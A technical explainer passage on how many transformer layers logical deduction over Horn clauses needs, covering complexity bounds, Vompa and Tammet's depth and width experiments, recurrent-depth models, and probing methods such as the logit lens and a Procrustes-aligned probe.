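Storing a set for every vertex also takes a wider hidden state than the string task, where each position stores only one pointer and a fixed width is enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives a construction whose width grows in proportion to the number of vertices. The model writes out a depth-first search one vertex at a time. Before each move, it checks whether any unvisited neighbour can reach the goal within a certain distance. The first two layers record the edges and collect each vertex's immediate neighbours, each further layer except the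 last doubles the radius of these neighbourhoods, and the last layer chooses the move. With k layers, the look-ahead is 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, so six layers give 9 and eight give 33.

Despite the paper's title, Ma and Sojoudi don't show a transformer learning this doubling. Their training proof covers only the two-layer version, which searches without extended look-ahead, and they fix its first layer in advance. The construction also needs attention without a causal mask. A larger radius doesn't guarantee a faster search, because the check only establishes that the goal is within range and doesn't pick the shortest route.

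A trained model that handles long paths in few layers isn't necessarily doubling its reach at each layer either. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a six-layer transformer to write the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a given leaf. Paths can have up to 15 steps, more than six layers can cover at one step each, but the model only needs to look ahead at forks. A tree with a 15-step path has no forks, so the model can follow the only link available at each node. The hardest fork splits the 15 nodes below the root into branches of eight and seven, so the model never has to look more than about seven steps ahead.

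Maltoni and Ferrara based this task on *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, in which a tree-climbing model climbed one level per layer and joined a few parallel paths near the end. Joining a few paths once extends the reach by a limited amount, and doubling requires joins in layer after layer. Maltoni and Ferrara's result is about trained weights, but their task is too shallow to distinguish doubling from a single round of joins. Their models also failed to learn the task when training didn't include the intermediate steps, except where they could exploit biases in the data.

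### Rules with several premises

All of these tasks correspond to rules with one premise, and two such rules always combine into another rule with one premise. For Horn clauses in general, if a rule has m premises and a rule with n premises concludes one of them, the combined rule can have up to m + n − 1 premises. Forward chaining combines a rule with a fact (n = 0), which removes a premise. Combining with a one-premise rule leaves the number unchanged, and combining with a rule that has more premises can increase it.

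A small case shows how quickly this gets out of hand:

- C ∧ D → Q
- E ∧ F → C
- I ∧ J → C
- G ∧ H → D
- K ∧ L → D

In one pass, the premise C can stay or be replaced by E ∧ F or I ∧ J, and D also has three options. This gives nine versions of the rule for Q. Eight are new, and four of those have four premises, such as E ∧ F ∧ G ∧ H → Q. If Q's rule had three premises, and each could be derived by two three-premise rules, there would be 27 versions, eight of them with nine premises. Forward chaining, by contrast, only has to track which of the eleven predicates in the smaller example it has proved.

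The longest rules grow with each further pass. If all rules have two premises and no predicate occurs twice, the longest rule for Q has 4 premises after one pass, 16 after two and 256 after three. With three-premise rules, the numbers are 9, 81 and 6,561.

A problem with 30 predicates would limit a rule for Q to 29 different premises, but it would hardly limit the number of rules. If each rule has one premise, there are only 30 × 29 = 870 possible rules between different predicates. If rules can have any number of premises, there are 2²⁹ possible sets of premises for Q alone, or more than 500 million.

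Most of these rules would be useless for any given query. Even on the simple chain, the second pass can produce B → E, which the proof doesn't need. Vompa and Tammet note that the number of such redundant rules can grow exponentially once rules have several premises. A reasoner could avoid many of them by combining rules in a good order, and **induced width** measures how good an order is. The reasoner removes predicates from the problem one at a time, in the given order. To remove C, it combines every rule that concludes C with every rule that uses C as a premise, then discards the originals. The order's induced width is roughly the number of predicates in the largest rule that appears along the way.

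Suppose the problem has only the rules C ∧ D → Q, E ∧ F → C and G ∧ H → D, along with S → E, S → F, S → G and S → H. Removing C and D first produces E ∧ F ∧ G ∧ H → Q, a rule with five predicates, and then removing E, F, G and H gives S → Q. Removing E, F, G and H first produces S → C and S → D, and then removing C and D also gives S → Q, but the model never has to handle a rule with more than three predicates.

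Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and for a highly interconnected problem even the best order may produce large rules. Large rules matter for a transformer because attention has to retrieve a rule's premises through hidden states of fixed size. Forward chaining never has to retrieve more premises at once than an original rule contains, whereas in rule synthesis the number grows with the induced width. Some problems with several premises per rule allow fast parallel methods, but Vompa and Tammet describe these as restricted cases, and complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any such method works for Horn clauses in general.

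If trained models do combine rules, then, models with too few layers for forward chaining should struggle most when rules have many premises, and extra width should help them. Vompa and Tammet tested this on RP problems of depth 5. With their standard width of 256, the percentages of correct direct answers were:

| Layers | One premise per rule | Two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 |
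| 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 |
| 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

The 4-layer models, which are too shallow for five rounds of forward chaining, lost 27 points of accuracy when rules went from one premise to three, while the 8-layer models lost only 8. Widening the 4-layer models from 128 to 512 raised their accuracy on three-premise rules from 63% to 72%, and extra width brought statistically significant gains only at this depth. These results fit the prediction, as do Vompa and Tammet's probe curves for one-premise problems.

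However, the 2-layer models got 84% of the one-premise problems right at depth 5, where guessing would give about 50%, even though doubling would take two layers only to depth 3. Statistical clues in the data probably account for much of that accuracy, and they could be helping the 4-layer models too.

The results on LP problems give more reason to doubt rule synthesis. Vompa and Tammet consider it especially plausible there, because the backbone's rules all run in the same direction, and LP rules also have fewer premises on average. But the same 4-layer models, trained on RP problems, scored only 58% on LP problems of depth 5, compared with 84% on RP problems with the usual mix of one to three premises. A model that had learned to combine rules should have transferred more of that ability to LP problems.

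## What a fixed number of layers can decide

A model may use some method other than forward chaining or rule synthesis, so a problem may need fewer layers than either of those requires. Complexity theory gives a limit that applies to every method. It classifies problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with input size, and here the resource is the number of layers.

### The worst-case argument

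The argument rests on two theorems and a conjecture:

- A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰.
- Deciding whether a query is provable from Horn clauses is a P-complete problem.
- TC⁰ is smaller than the class P. Nobody has proved this, but complexity theorists widely believe it.

Together these imply that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide every Horn problem correctly.

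TC⁰ contains the functions that can be computed by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, and gates can have any number of inputs. There is one circuit for each input length n. The number of gates may grow polynomially with n (like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ), but the depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, must stay the same for every n. These circuits can multiply and divide whole numbers of any length.

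A transformer layer translates into a circuit like this because attention mostly adds up contributions from many tokens in parallel, and threshold gates can add a long list of numbers in constant depth. Each layer becomes a fixed number of gate levels, so a fixed number of layers does too. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal established this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) for numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far higher than is practical. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length, or if the input includes polynomially many blank "padding" tokens to give the model more room to compute.

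P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomially many steps. Horn provability takes only linear time, but it is P-complete, which means that a very simple translation can turn any other problem in P into a Horn problem. If Horn problems had a very fast parallel solution, so would every other problem in P.

Circuits show how the translation works. Any polynomial-time computation can be laid out as a circuit with polynomially many gates, whose depth may grow with the input. To turn the circuit into a Horn problem, we give each wire w two predicates, "w is 1" and "w is 0". An AND gate with inputs u and v and output w becomes three rules:

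- u is 1 ∧ v is 1 → w is 1
- u is 0 → w is 0
- v is 0 → w is 0

OR and NOT gates work similarly. The circuit's input values become the facts, and the query is whether the final output is 1. Forward chaining then evaluates the circuit gate by gate. If an eight-layer transformer could decide every Horn problem, it could evaluate circuits of any depth. Since the transformer is equivalent to a constant-depth circuit, constant-depth circuits could then solve every problem in P. None of these rules has more than two premises, so SimpleLogic's limit of three doesn't make the general problem easier.

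The conclusion applies when problem size has no limit. A fixed number of layers could still be enough to solve every problem with 30 predicates. Such problems have a proof depth of at most 29, so Zhang and colleagues' hand-built construction would solve them all with 31 layers. The argument also doesn't show which problems a given model fails on, and the hard ones may be rare among randomly generated problems.

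### When every rule has one premise

If every rule has one premise, the rules are the edges of a directed graph, and a query is provable if some path leads to it from a fact. A fixed number of layers probably isn't enough for this problem either, because it is complete for NL, a class inside P that complexity theorists also expect to be larger than TC⁰. But here the number of layers only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of vertices.

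Merrill and Sabharwal prove this with a transformer that repeats a block of two layers. After p repetitions, a table entry B(i, j) for each pair of vertices records whether a path of at most 2ᵖ steps leads from i to j. In each repetition, the first layer checks, for every triple of vertices i, j and k, whether the table already records paths from i to k and from k to j. The second layer sets B(i, j) to true if it does for at least one k. Each repetition therefore doubles the maximum path length the table covers, much like the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found in trained models.

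Another 17 layers prepare the table and one reads out the answer, so a graph with n vertices needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. That is 28 layers for 30 vertices and 32 for 128. 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion vertices, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as practically unbounded.

Input length would become the obstacle long before that. The construction needs n³ padding tokens to hold the triples, which is 27,000 for 30 vertices and about 2.1 million for 128, while Vompa and Tammet cap their problems at 1,024 tokens. The construction shows how slowly the number of layers can grow, but it isn't a realistic estimate of what a small trained model needs.

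For Horn clauses in general, even logarithmic growth in depth is unlikely to be enough. NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time that grows like a fixed power of log n. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, unless NC equals P, a transformer whose depth grows like any fixed power of log n cannot decide every Horn problem. So although doubling works for chains and graphs, rule synthesis probably won't work as quickly once rules can have several premises.

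According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer that writes a chain of thought with a number of tokens proportional to log n still computes only functions in TC⁰. The chain has to grow faster than log n to take the model beyond TC⁰, whereas adding layers in proportion to log n is enough for graph reachability.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds solutions with logarithmic depth, though on a different task. The model reads a series of shuffles of five objects and has to give their combined effect after each one. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers and measured the longest series each could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Every doubling of that length required about 4.8 more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles to the length it could handle.

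There is less evidence that transformers learn such a solution for graph reachability during training. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, but it also cites Saparov and colleagues' finding that the task becomes harder to learn as graphs grow.

### Does a proof of depth δ need δ layers?

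Vompa and Tammet go further than the worst-case argument. They argue that if attention performs only one retrieval step per layer, a model with L layers cannot consistently solve problems of depth δ > L, so the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to δ.

P-completeness makes it unlikely that the number of layers grows only like a power of log n, but it doesn't imply linear growth, because the number could still grow like the square root of the problem size. The linear claim depends entirely on the assumption about retrieval, including that a layer retrieves only facts. If a layer can also retrieve rules, rule synthesis becomes possible, and chains need far fewer layers. The linear bound therefore applies to forward chaining rather than to transformers in general.

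Rules with several premises don't always restore the linear bound. For example, the query I has depth 8 given the facts A and S and the eight rules A ∧ S → B, B ∧ S → C, and so on up to H ∧ S → I. In the first layer, the model could prove B and also drop S from every remaining rule, because S is a fact. This leaves a chain of seven one-premise steps, which a model that doubles the number of steps it covers with each layer can complete in three more layers. The linear bound is more plausible for problems whose premises all need long proofs of their own.

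If a trained model could not go beyond one round per layer, its accuracy should fall sharply once δ exceeds L. Vompa and Tammet's 4-layer models, trained on RP problems, show no such break. The percentages of correct direct answers were:

| Proof depth | RP, one premise per rule | RP, one to three premises | RP, three premises | LP, one to three premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 92 | 89 | 71 |
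| 3 | 95 | 90 | 78 | 65 |
| 4 | 93 | 86 | 70 | 60 |
| 5 | 92 | 84 | 65 | 58 |
| 6 | 92 | 81 | 60 | 57 |

Accuracy declines gradually from depth 2 onwards, and it hardly declines on one-premise problems, where the 2-layer models scored between 84% and 86% at every depth from 2 to 6. If these models were following proofs step by step, they should have scored lower on deeper problems. The results don't refute the linear bound, because a model can also score well by using statistical clues. From depth 4 onwards, the 4-layer models did little better than guessing on LP problems, where clues learned from RP are less useful.

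The 8-layer models have enough layers for six rounds of forward chaining, and possibly for reading the problem and giving the answer as well. They did well on RP problems of depth 5, even when every rule had three premises. But on LP problems they scored only 69% at depth 5 and 62% at depth 6. So having enough layers for forward chaining doesn't guarantee that a model learns to do it reliably.

### Training a model to answer directly

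Vompa and Tammet's standard 8-layer model has four attention heads per layer and about 2.2 million parameters without feed-forward parts. They trained it from scratch on 700,000 RP problems with at most 30 predicates and depths up to 6. An augmentation meant to remove statistical clues doubled the number of problems. Full training took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

When a model is trained only on direct answers, each problem gives it a single label, "provable" or "unprovable", with no indication of how to reach it. Vompa and Tammet therefore introduced the **corrective objective**, which trains the model on direct answers and chain of thought together. Each training sequence contains the problem, then the direct answer, then a written derivation that ends in an answer. The problem has a bidirectional mask, and the direct answer and the derivation can both attend to it but not to each other.

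Because of this separation, the model cannot copy its direct answer from the derivation, so the derivation can help only by changing the weights that both kinds of answer share. To write the next conclusion, the model has to learn to match known predicates with the premises of rules, and direct prediction could use the same ability.

The corrective objective raised direct accuracy on LP problems within the training limits by 18.9 percentage points (± 8.4), averaged over configurations with and without the other components. With the bidirectional mask and the augmentation in place, it raised accuracy from 65.6% to 85.7% on LP and from 83.3% to 98.4% on RP. It did not improve chain of thought. Training on direct answers and derivations as separate examples worked about as well (85.3% on LP), so the benefit comes from learning both tasks rather than from putting them in one sequence.

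Vompa and Tammet interpret this as pushing direct prediction towards forward chaining, the method the derivations demonstrate. That is plausible, but the accuracy gain alone doesn't establish it. The derivations also provide many more training targets per problem, which could help the model learn useful representations without teaching it to run forward chaining inside its layers.

Without such training, pretrained models can be much less accurate when they answer directly than when they use chain of thought. Vompa and Tammet gave open models with about 30 billion parameters one worked example and asked them to solve LP and RP problems. When the models answered directly, their accuracy fell to about 50% on LP problems from depth 2 onwards and below 70% on RP problems beyond depth 2. With chain of thought, Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both. Vompa and Tammet tested no larger models, so we can't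 tell from these results how today's leading models would do.

### How many layers close the gap

To see whether more layers could close the gap, Vompa and Tammet trained models with 8 to 128 layers on the same RP problems and tested them on LP. These are the percentages of correct answers on problems with at most 30 predicates:

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | CoT, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | CoT, depth 7–12 |
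|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Within the training depths, the gap disappears. On deeper problems, direct prediction improves a great deal but remains behind, even though 128 layers is far more than the 12 rounds that the deepest problems need. Accuracy also falls between 64 and 96 layers, so differences of a few points between neighbouring rows may reflect random variation between training runs.

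Width did not have the same effect. Vompa and Tammet compared the deeper models with 8-layer models that had more attention heads and a similar number of parameters. The best of these had 11 heads and scored 93.0% on LP problems within the training depths, while the one with 16 heads scored 90.6%. The standard model scored 87.2% when trained for 60 passes through the data instead of 15.

Vompa and Tammet also determined how many layers direct prediction needed to come within one percentage point of chain of thought at every depth up to 6, and to stay there in all larger models:

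| Test problems | Up to 30 predicates | Up to 60 predicates |
|---|---|---|
| RP | 16 | 8 |
| LP* | 24 | 64 |
| LP | 48 | 32 |

Some of these thresholds are low only because chain of thought did worse. On RP problems with up to 60 predicates, twice the training limit, the 8-layer model got 96.9% right when it answered directly and 95.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. A longer derivation gives the model more chances to make a mistake. For problems deeper than 6, direct prediction met the criterion only on RP with up to 60 predicates, at 128 layers, where chain of thought got only 81.0% right.

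Extra layers did not help without the corrective objective. Models trained only on direct answers scored 65.6% on LP with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32. The 16-layer model reached only 52.3% even on RP, the kind of problem it was trained on. Its low scores must come from training rather than a lack of capacity, since a 16-layer model could in principle compute whatever an 8-layer model computes and pass the result through the remaining layers.

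Vompa and Tammet conclude that the corrective objective makes direct prediction learnable in deep models. But all of these models also trained on the augmented data, which makes learning harder. Without the corrective objective, the augmentation lowered RP accuracy in 8-layer models by an average of 27.5 points. The experiment therefore does not show whether deeper models would also fail on the original data.

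### Why so many layers are puzzling

Forward chaining needs six layers for a proof of depth 6, plus perhaps one to read the problem and one to answer, so it doesn't explain why matching chain of thought on LP should take 48. Rule synthesis needs even fewer layers when it works. With several premises per rule, it can require an enormous amount of computation, but most of that is combining many rules in parallel, so extra width should help at least as much as extra layers. Rule synthesis also fits poorly with Vompa and Tammet's finding that intermediate conclusions increasingly appear as "provable" to their probe in deeper models, because combining A → B and B → C into A → C doesn't prove B.

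They describe the number of layers as "essentially exponential", but their data can't establish how it grows with proof depth, because each kind of problem has only one threshold, covering all depths up to 6. The criterion is also strict. On RP, 8 layers already gave 98.4%, which is close to what forward chaining would predict. Many of the extra layers are needed to transfer to LP and to eliminate the last few errors.

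Vompa and Tammet suggest that deep models spread a single deduction over several layers. A hidden state has to hold many features in a limited number of dimensions, so the features interfere with one another when attention retrieves them. Repeating the retrieval could reduce the resulting error, which would explain why a model benefits from having many more layers than proof steps. But interference should also decrease in a wider model, and widening the 8-layer models brought no statistically significant gain. Vompa and Tammet also raise the possibility that the models learn a mixture of forward chaining and rule synthesis.

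Vompa and Tammet's model with a single trained layer, applied eight times, suggests a problem with training rather than a need for 48 different layers. With a feed-forward part, it scored 95.9% on LP problems within the training depths, nearly as much as the ordinary 16-layer model without a feed-forward part. At depths 7 to 12 it scored 63.4%, the same as an ordinary 8-layer model with a feed-forward part. But they report results only for eight applications of the layer, and a repeated layer can be applied more times to a harder problem.

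### Running the same layers for longer

A recurrent-depth transformer passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times. The TC⁰ limit still applies if the number of passes is fixed, because the depth is then fixed too, but not if the number of passes grows with the problem.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this on multi-hop questions, where the model has to recall facts from its weights. The dataset had 200 entities and 10 relations, and the model reused a block of four layers. Training started with two hops and added another each time the model reached 95% accuracy. The model learned questions of up to 16 hops with eight passes through the block, and up to 13 with six.

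Eight passes through four layers amount to 32 layers, or two per hop, and six passes amount to slightly fewer than two layers per hop. This looks like the one-hop-at-a-time pattern that Yao and colleagues found in ordinary models. If the model had doubled its reach even once per pass, eight passes would have been enough for 256 hops.

The model could also answer longer questions than those it was trained on, but only if it ran for more passes than in training. With extra passes, the model trained with eight reached 24 hops. How far a model could go beyond its training questions depended on how many passes it had trained with. When all models trained on questions of up to 12 hops, the one trained with six passes reached 14 hops and the one trained with eight reached 19. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned fewer hops than recurrent models of the same total depth, and none could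 answer questions longer than those in training.

More passes eventually do harm, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They found that the margin between the correct answer's score and that of its nearest competitor rose with the number of passes, peaked and then fell. The peak was lower for longer questions. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline and raised the number of hops the model could learn.

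The results above come from a corrected version of the experiment. In an earlier version of the dataset, the last few relations in a chain nearly determined the answer, whatever came before. Models trained on that dataset with up to 40 hops and only four passes, or 16 layers, also did well on 80 hops, which seemed to show that each layer resolved several hops. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced individual hidden states with states from another question, only those near the end of the chain made much difference. They then made every relation a one-to-one mapping of all the entities, so that no short ending could reveal the answer. A similar shortcut could explain the high accuracy with few layers in Vompa and Tammet's experiments.

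Recurrence can help a transformer recall and combine stored facts because each pass through the same layers can use those facts again. Kohli and colleagues found that an 8-layer model failed completely on two-hop questions about facts it had seen only in isolation, while a 4-layer block applied twice answered some of them correctly. Deduction from a prompt doesn't need this advantage, since every layer has access to the rules in the prompt. Any benefit from recurrence there would have to come from learning one reusable step.

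Even for recall, changing the training data can work in place of recurrence. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an ordinary 8-layer model on two-hop questions with 200 entities and 20 relations. They showed each fact both in its normal form and with a placeholder in front, which put it in the position of a second hop. The model then answered two-hop questions that combined facts it had never seen together. This worked only if the training data still included two-hop questions and the facts in those questions also appeared in the new format. The study covers only two hops, so it doesn't show whether changing the training data could also replace the extra passes that longer chains require.

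## Reading a provability score from each layer

A model answers only after its last layer, so its accuracy can't show at which layer it arrives at the answer. But a researcher can run the model's own answer calculation on an earlier layer. In Vompa and Tammet's models, this calculation normalises the last hidden state, then takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's vector of output weights. The result for each token is called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the answer. For direct prediction, only the logits for "provable" and "unprovable" matter.

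The same calculation runs on any layer, since the hidden state has the same length throughout the model. The result could be meaningful because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If layer 3 adds something that the output weights score as "provable", that contribution remains at layer 8 unless a layer in between cancels it. Applying the final normalisation and output weights to earlier layers is called the logit lens.

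The logit lens assumes that early layers represent "provable" in the same direction as the last layer. Training doesn't enforce this, because the loss depends only on the model's output. Vompa and Tammet tested the assumption on each token's role, such as fact or premise, which they knew for every token. From layer to layer, the hidden states became less similar to the vectors that mark these roles in the input. Much of the role information was still there in different directions, since rotating each layer's hidden states back towards the input made it possible again to separate tokens that had a given role from tokens that didn't.

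If "provable" moves in the same way, the logit lens can show the wrong verdict at a layer that already holds the right one. The test on roles makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because the model is given the roles at the start and only has to preserve them, whereas it has to work out provability.

### Four readers

The other readers correct for this movement or avoid relying on the output weights.

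The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues' *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), applies a matrix and a constant shift to each layer's hidden states before using the output weights. Training adjusts the matrix and shift to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones, whether or not those are correct.

A linear classifier probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (2017), learns its own weights for a layer instead of using the model's output weights. It learns them from labels that the researcher supplies. For logic problems, the labels could be the model's own answers or a solver's results on whether each query is provable.

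Vompa and Tammet's Procrustes-aligned probe rotates an earlier layer's hidden states to match those of the last layer as closely as possible, then applies the model's output weights unchanged.

| Reader | What the researcher fits for each layer | What the fit tries to match | Free parameters at width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a shift | The model's final output probabilities | 65,792 |
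| Linear classifier | One weight vector and a constant | Labels that the researcher supplies | 257 |
| Procrustes-aligned probe | A rotation or reflection | The last layer's hidden states | 32,640 |

The linear classifier has far fewer parameters than the tuned lens or the Procrustes-aligned probe, but it uses all of them to separate provable from unprovable queries. It can put a large weight on a faint feature and learn statistical clues to the label that the model does not use, so it may succeed at an earlier layer than the other readers. It is therefore useful for finding where the label first becomes extractable, but a poor guide to where the model's own answer settles.

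A classifier's results also depend on how much training data it gets. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict how badly a language model would do on the next token. On one small model, the probe's score stayed near 0.15 with up to 450 training examples per dimension of the hidden state, then rose to 0.215 with 600. Repeated runs with the smaller amounts of data agreed closely, so the low score looked reliable even though the probe needed more data. If a researcher trains a separate classifier for each layer, differences between layers could partly reflect how much data each classifier needed.

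### The Procrustes alignment

To fit the rotation for a layer, Vompa and Tammet run the model on a sample of its training problems and record the tokens' hidden states at that layer and at the last one. They stack these as the rows of two matrices, H for the earlier layer and H\* for the last, so that the same row in both belongs to the same token. They then look for the matrix R that minimises

‖HR − H\*‖, subject to RᵀR = I

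where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The condition RᵀR = I makes R orthogonal, which means that it can rotate and reflect the hidden states but cannot change their lengths or the angles between them.

This problem has a standard solution that needs no iterative training. Because R preserves lengths, expanding the square gives

‖HR − H\*‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖H\*‖² − 2 tr(RᵀHᵀH\*)

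where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R is the one that makes this trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes HᵀH\* as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ΣZ), with Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives

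R = UVᵀ

With R fixed, the score for a new problem takes four steps:

1. Multiply the hidden state h by R to get the aligned state hR.
2. Normalise it with the model's final RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight.
3. Multiply the result by the output weights for "provable" and for "unprovable" to get two logits, z₁ and z₂.
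4. Apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into a probability: e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂).

This probability is the provability score. It depends only on the difference between the two logits. At an early layer, the full calculation might favour some third token, but the score would show only how "provable" compares with "unprovable". At the last layer, R is the identity matrix, so for the token from which the model answers, the probe makes the same comparison as the model.

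### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the learned weights in the normalisation are all 1. Two calibration tokens have the states (2, 0) and (0, 1) at an early layer, and (0, 3) and (−2, 0) at the last layer. HᵀH\* then has the rows (0, 6) and (−2, 0). In its decomposition, U is the identity matrix, the diagonal entries of Σ are 6 and 2, and Vᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R therefore equals Vᵀ, which turns every vector (x, y) a quarter turn anticlockwise to (−y, x).

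The calibration states become (0, 2) and (−1, 0). They now point in the right directions but are still too short, because rotation doesn't change their length. This doesn't matter here because the normalisation removes differences in overall length.

Suppose a query's early hidden state is (3, −3), and the output weights are (1, 1) for "provable" and (0, −1) for "unprovable".

| | Logit lens | Procrustes-aligned probe |
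|---|---|---|
| State before normalisation | (3, −3) | (3, 3) |
| State after normalisation | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Logit for "provable" | 0 | 2 |
| Logit for "unprovable" | 1 | −1 |
| Provability score | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The logit lens scores "unprovable" somewhat higher than "provable", while the aligned probe scores "provable" much higher, although both use the same hidden state and output weights.

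### In what sense the probe is training-free

Vompa and Tammet's probe, which they call training-free, reuses the model's output weights, computes the rotation with a formula, and uses no provability labels in the fit. The rotation is still fitted to data, though, and its targets are hidden states that training has shaped to produce the right answer. Suppose an early layer records how many rules a problem has, and problems with many rules tend to get the verdict "provable". The rotation could then turn the rule count towards the "provable" direction, and the probe would show a verdict before the model had derived anything.

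This method is limited because a rotation cannot amplify a weak feature. The rotation also has to fit all the tokens and all 256 dimensions at once, so it can't be fitted to the verdict in particular. The tuned lens is less restricted, because its matrix can also stretch and shrink vectors.

The restriction can also make the probe miss information. The fit minimises squared distances, so it depends most on the directions in which hidden states vary most. In the smallest GPT-2 model, Carmichael's probe used a direction almost perpendicular to the main direction of variation, and the ten largest directions of variation accounted for only 3.7% of the probe's direction. If an early layer also stores provability in a direction along which hidden states vary little, the rotation may not align it with the output weights.

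The published formula also has no constant shift, so it can't correct for a change in the average hidden state. The calibration problems come from the training data, which for these models consists of RP problems, so the rotation may fit LP problems less well. To justify using rotations, Vompa and Tammet cite Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024), who found that successive layers of transformer decoders match almost perfectly after alignment. But Vompa and Tammet's probe aligns each layer directly with the final layer, which may be many layers away, and small mismatches between neighbouring layers could add up. A score near one half can therefore mean either that the model hasn't yet computed an answer or that the alignment fails to recover it.

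### Three meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to three different probabilities. The provability score is the probability of "provable", and computing it doesn't require the correct answer. Vompa and Tammet's published curves show the probability of the correct label, which is the provability score if the query is provable and one minus the score if it isn't. Computing this probability therefore requires knowing the correct answer. The third is the probability that the model will eventually give a particular answer, right or wrong, which a probe can estimate.

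Suppose the query in the example is unprovable, but the model answers "provable". At the early layer, the provability score is 0.95, so the probability of the correct label is 0.05. A good predictor of the model's final answer should give "provable" a high probability. If later layers instead change the answer to "unprovable", the early layer's score and probability of the correct label stay the same, but a good predictor should favour "unprovable".

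A curve for the correct label therefore mixes how settled a verdict is with whether it is right. When a model settles on the wrong answer, the curve goes towards zero. A bias towards one label can also look like indecision. If an early layer gives every query a score of 0.9, and half of the queries are provable, the probability of the correct label is 0.9 for the provable half and 0.1 for the rest, which averages to 0.5. Plotting provable and unprovable queries separately would reveal the bias.

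Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, gave multiple-choice questions to Llama 3.1-8B, a pretrained model with 32 layers, and had it write an explanation before choosing an option. They trained linear classifiers to predict the model's choice from the layer-18 hidden state of the last prompt token, which is computed before the model writes anything. The classifiers did better than chance on all eight sets of questions, and on ARC, a set of science questions, they correctly predicted the model's choice 88% of the time.

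The same kind of classifier could not predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. Ashok and May attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge that would reveal the error. For provability, predicting errors should also be difficult because there are only two possible answers, so anyone who could reliably predict both the model's answer and whether it was wrong could work out the correct label. An accurate error predictor would therefore have to extract a correct answer that the model had failed to give.

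A score of 0.95 also doesn't mean the verdict is right 95% of the time. If the output weights were twice as large, the logits in the example would be 4 and −2 and the score would be 0.998, even though the hidden state would be the same. Ashok and May deal with this by calibrating their classifiers on separate questions. They find the lowest threshold above which at least 90% of predictions match the model's eventual answer, and accept only predictions above it. Across 27 datasets, using these predictions in place of the written reasoning reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. One could choose a threshold for each layer in the same way to decide when a provability score has "settled".

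### Criticisms of probing

The most common criticism of probes is that they can extract information the model doesn't use. Carmichael cites a review by Belinkov (2022) for this point and accepts that it applies to the new probes, which measure only what a linear function can extract. A probe may also detect something other than what its designer intended. Carmichael mentions a probe for strategic deception, built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, that sometimes responded to text about deception when nobody was deceiving anyone.

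The Procrustes-aligned probe partly avoids the problem because its output weights are the ones that produce the model's answer, so the model certainly uses what they pick up at the last layer. But no part of the model applies the rotation to an earlier layer. Later layers could compute the answer again from the other tokens without using the verdict that the probe finds at layer 3. The score at layer 3 would then reflect a verdict that was available but had no effect on the answer.

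Another criticism is that a probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the hidden states. Carmichael ran a similar test on GPT-2 by shuffling the labels, and the probe's correlation with the model's errors fell from 0.292 to an average of 0.014.

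The Procrustes-aligned probe is fitted without provability labels, so there are none to shuffle as a control. A comparable test would shuffle the rows of H\* before fitting the rotation, so that each early state is paired with the final state of a different token. Another would apply the whole method to an untrained model. If either test still produced high scores for the correct label, the trained model's original scores would be much less convincing.

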